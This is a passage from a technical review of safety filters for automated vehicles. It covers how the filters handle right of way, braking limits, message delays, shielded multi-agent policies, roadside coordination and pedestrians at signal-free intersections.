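Some of these entries violate the right of way. In one example, a simulated car entered just ahead of a circulating one, which had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The human driver had waited 5.4 seconds in the same situation. The filter checks only whether the cars can avoid a collision, so it allows an entry that forces another car to give way. Such entries can reduce total delay, but they break the traffic rules that the recorded drivers were following.

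The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the policies drive better than people. The simulated cars also had access to their neighbours' routes, while a human driver often cannot tell whether a circulating car is about to leave the roundabout. Testing the policies with a yield rule would show how much of the 14% comes from better information.

### Braking strength and late messages

The guarantee holds only if cars move exactly as the filter's equations predict, and only at the moments when the controller takes a new measurement. On a wet road where a car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes 24 metres instead of 16, so the filter would let the car get 8 metres too close.

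In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş and van Wijk (2026) present a method that allows for this kind of error. It estimates unknown quantities in the model while the system runs, including how strongly the system responds to commands. It also calculates a limit on the error of each estimate and tightens the safety condition accordingly. They prove that the system remains safe under these conditions. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* addresses errors in the measured state, such as a wrong position. Both methods are general, so engineers would still have to combine them with the rule for sharing distance between cars.

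The guarantee also assumes that every message is accurate and arrives without delay. The required clearance of 10 cm leaves little room for error, since a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 7 milliseconds. If the car ahead began full braking just after its last report, 0.2 seconds ago, and the follower assumes it is still holding 50 km/h, the car ahead will stop 2.8 metres short of where the follower predicts. A filter that allowed for such delays would need much longer gaps and would lose some of the time saved at the roundabout.

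A crowded radio channel can cause longer delays. *Mode 0* (2026) compared two ways of sharing the channel at a critical load. The longest time a vehicle's safety information went without an update averaged 841 milliseconds with conventional reservations and 385 milliseconds with the proposed scheme. A car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres in 841 milliseconds.

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained policies with delayed messages and enlarged the safety margins in their barrier shield. Like Xu and colleagues, they penalised the policies when the shield intervened. They tested the policies on 1:10 scale cars with onboard sensors, on a miniature highway and an oval track with up to two obstacles. The shielded policies trained with delays had no collisions. On the highway with two obstacles,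 a version without the shield had three collisions, and a shielded version trained without delays had two.

These results are encouraging because they come from physical vehicles, but the counts are small. The Wi-Fi delay on the track was 10 to 20 milliseconds, while Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 on public networks. In simulations with a fixed delay of two steps, their shielded policies still had two collisions over 50 test episodes, compared with 42 for the unshielded version. Their shield checks a barrier condition at the current moment and makes an emergency stop when no action passes, so it lacks the recursive feasibility of the Aachen filter.

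Xu and colleagues plan to test their filter in the laboratory. Such tests are needed because the earlier benchmark with model cars had many collisions.

### Drivers and pedestrians outside the system

The proof holds only if every vehicle broadcasts its route, uses only its share of the spare distance and brakes when necessary. Human drivers do none of this reliably, and pedestrians have no radio to broadcast a route. Xu and colleagues leave human drivers and pedestrians for future work.

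In *CoSafe*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated automated vehicles among human-driven cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A roadside computer combines its own sensor data with the vehicles' reports and planned paths, then predicts the next three seconds. If it finds a danger, it sends new paths to the automated vehicles at risk. These paths avoid one another and the predicted paths of all other road users, which the computer treats as fixed.

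Across seven driving systems, CoSafe cut collisions from 371 to 30. Most of the remaining failures came from perception errors. The system has no proof of safety, because its predictions of people's behavior may be wrong. When vehicles are already too close for any forward path to work, it stops them all, which can leave them blocking one another.

One of CoSafe's tests shows why corrections need to be coordinated. A driving system called TCP had 21 collisions without protection, 2 with CoSafe, and 82 when each endangered vehicle received the path that was best for it alone. The Aachen filter avoids conflicting corrections by dividing the spare distance in advance, but only among vehicles that follow the rule.

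CoSafe also worked fairly well when communication was poor. TCP had 6 collisions when commands arrived half a second late and 3 when 30% of them were lost. However, Wang and colleagues disrupted only the messages from the roadside computer to the vehicles. The computer still received its reports on time, so a real network could cause more problems.

*Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) adds a barrier condition that keeps cars out of an ellipse around anyone who unexpectedly steps into the road. The ellipse extends farther in front of the pedestrian than behind. A car that detects the pedestrian alerts the others. Cars on the same road slow down and, if necessary, steer around the pedestrian, while the remaining cars recalculate their paths.

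In one simulation, a car detected a pedestrian 18 metres away, slowed to 2.8 m/s and steered past. In another, a car stopped completely. The researchers deliberately used low speeds in the first simulation. At 50 km/h, a car with their braking limit of 5 m/s² would need 19 metres to stop, so it would have to steer as well.

The length of the ellipse is a minimum distance plus a term proportional to

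pedestrian's speed × distance to the car × car's speed.

This term is zero for a pedestrian standing still, so the ellipse shrinks to its minimum however fast the car is going, even though a child waiting at the kerb could start running a moment later. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos are still studying when their conditions can be met, so their method does not yet guarantee that a car will always have a safe action.
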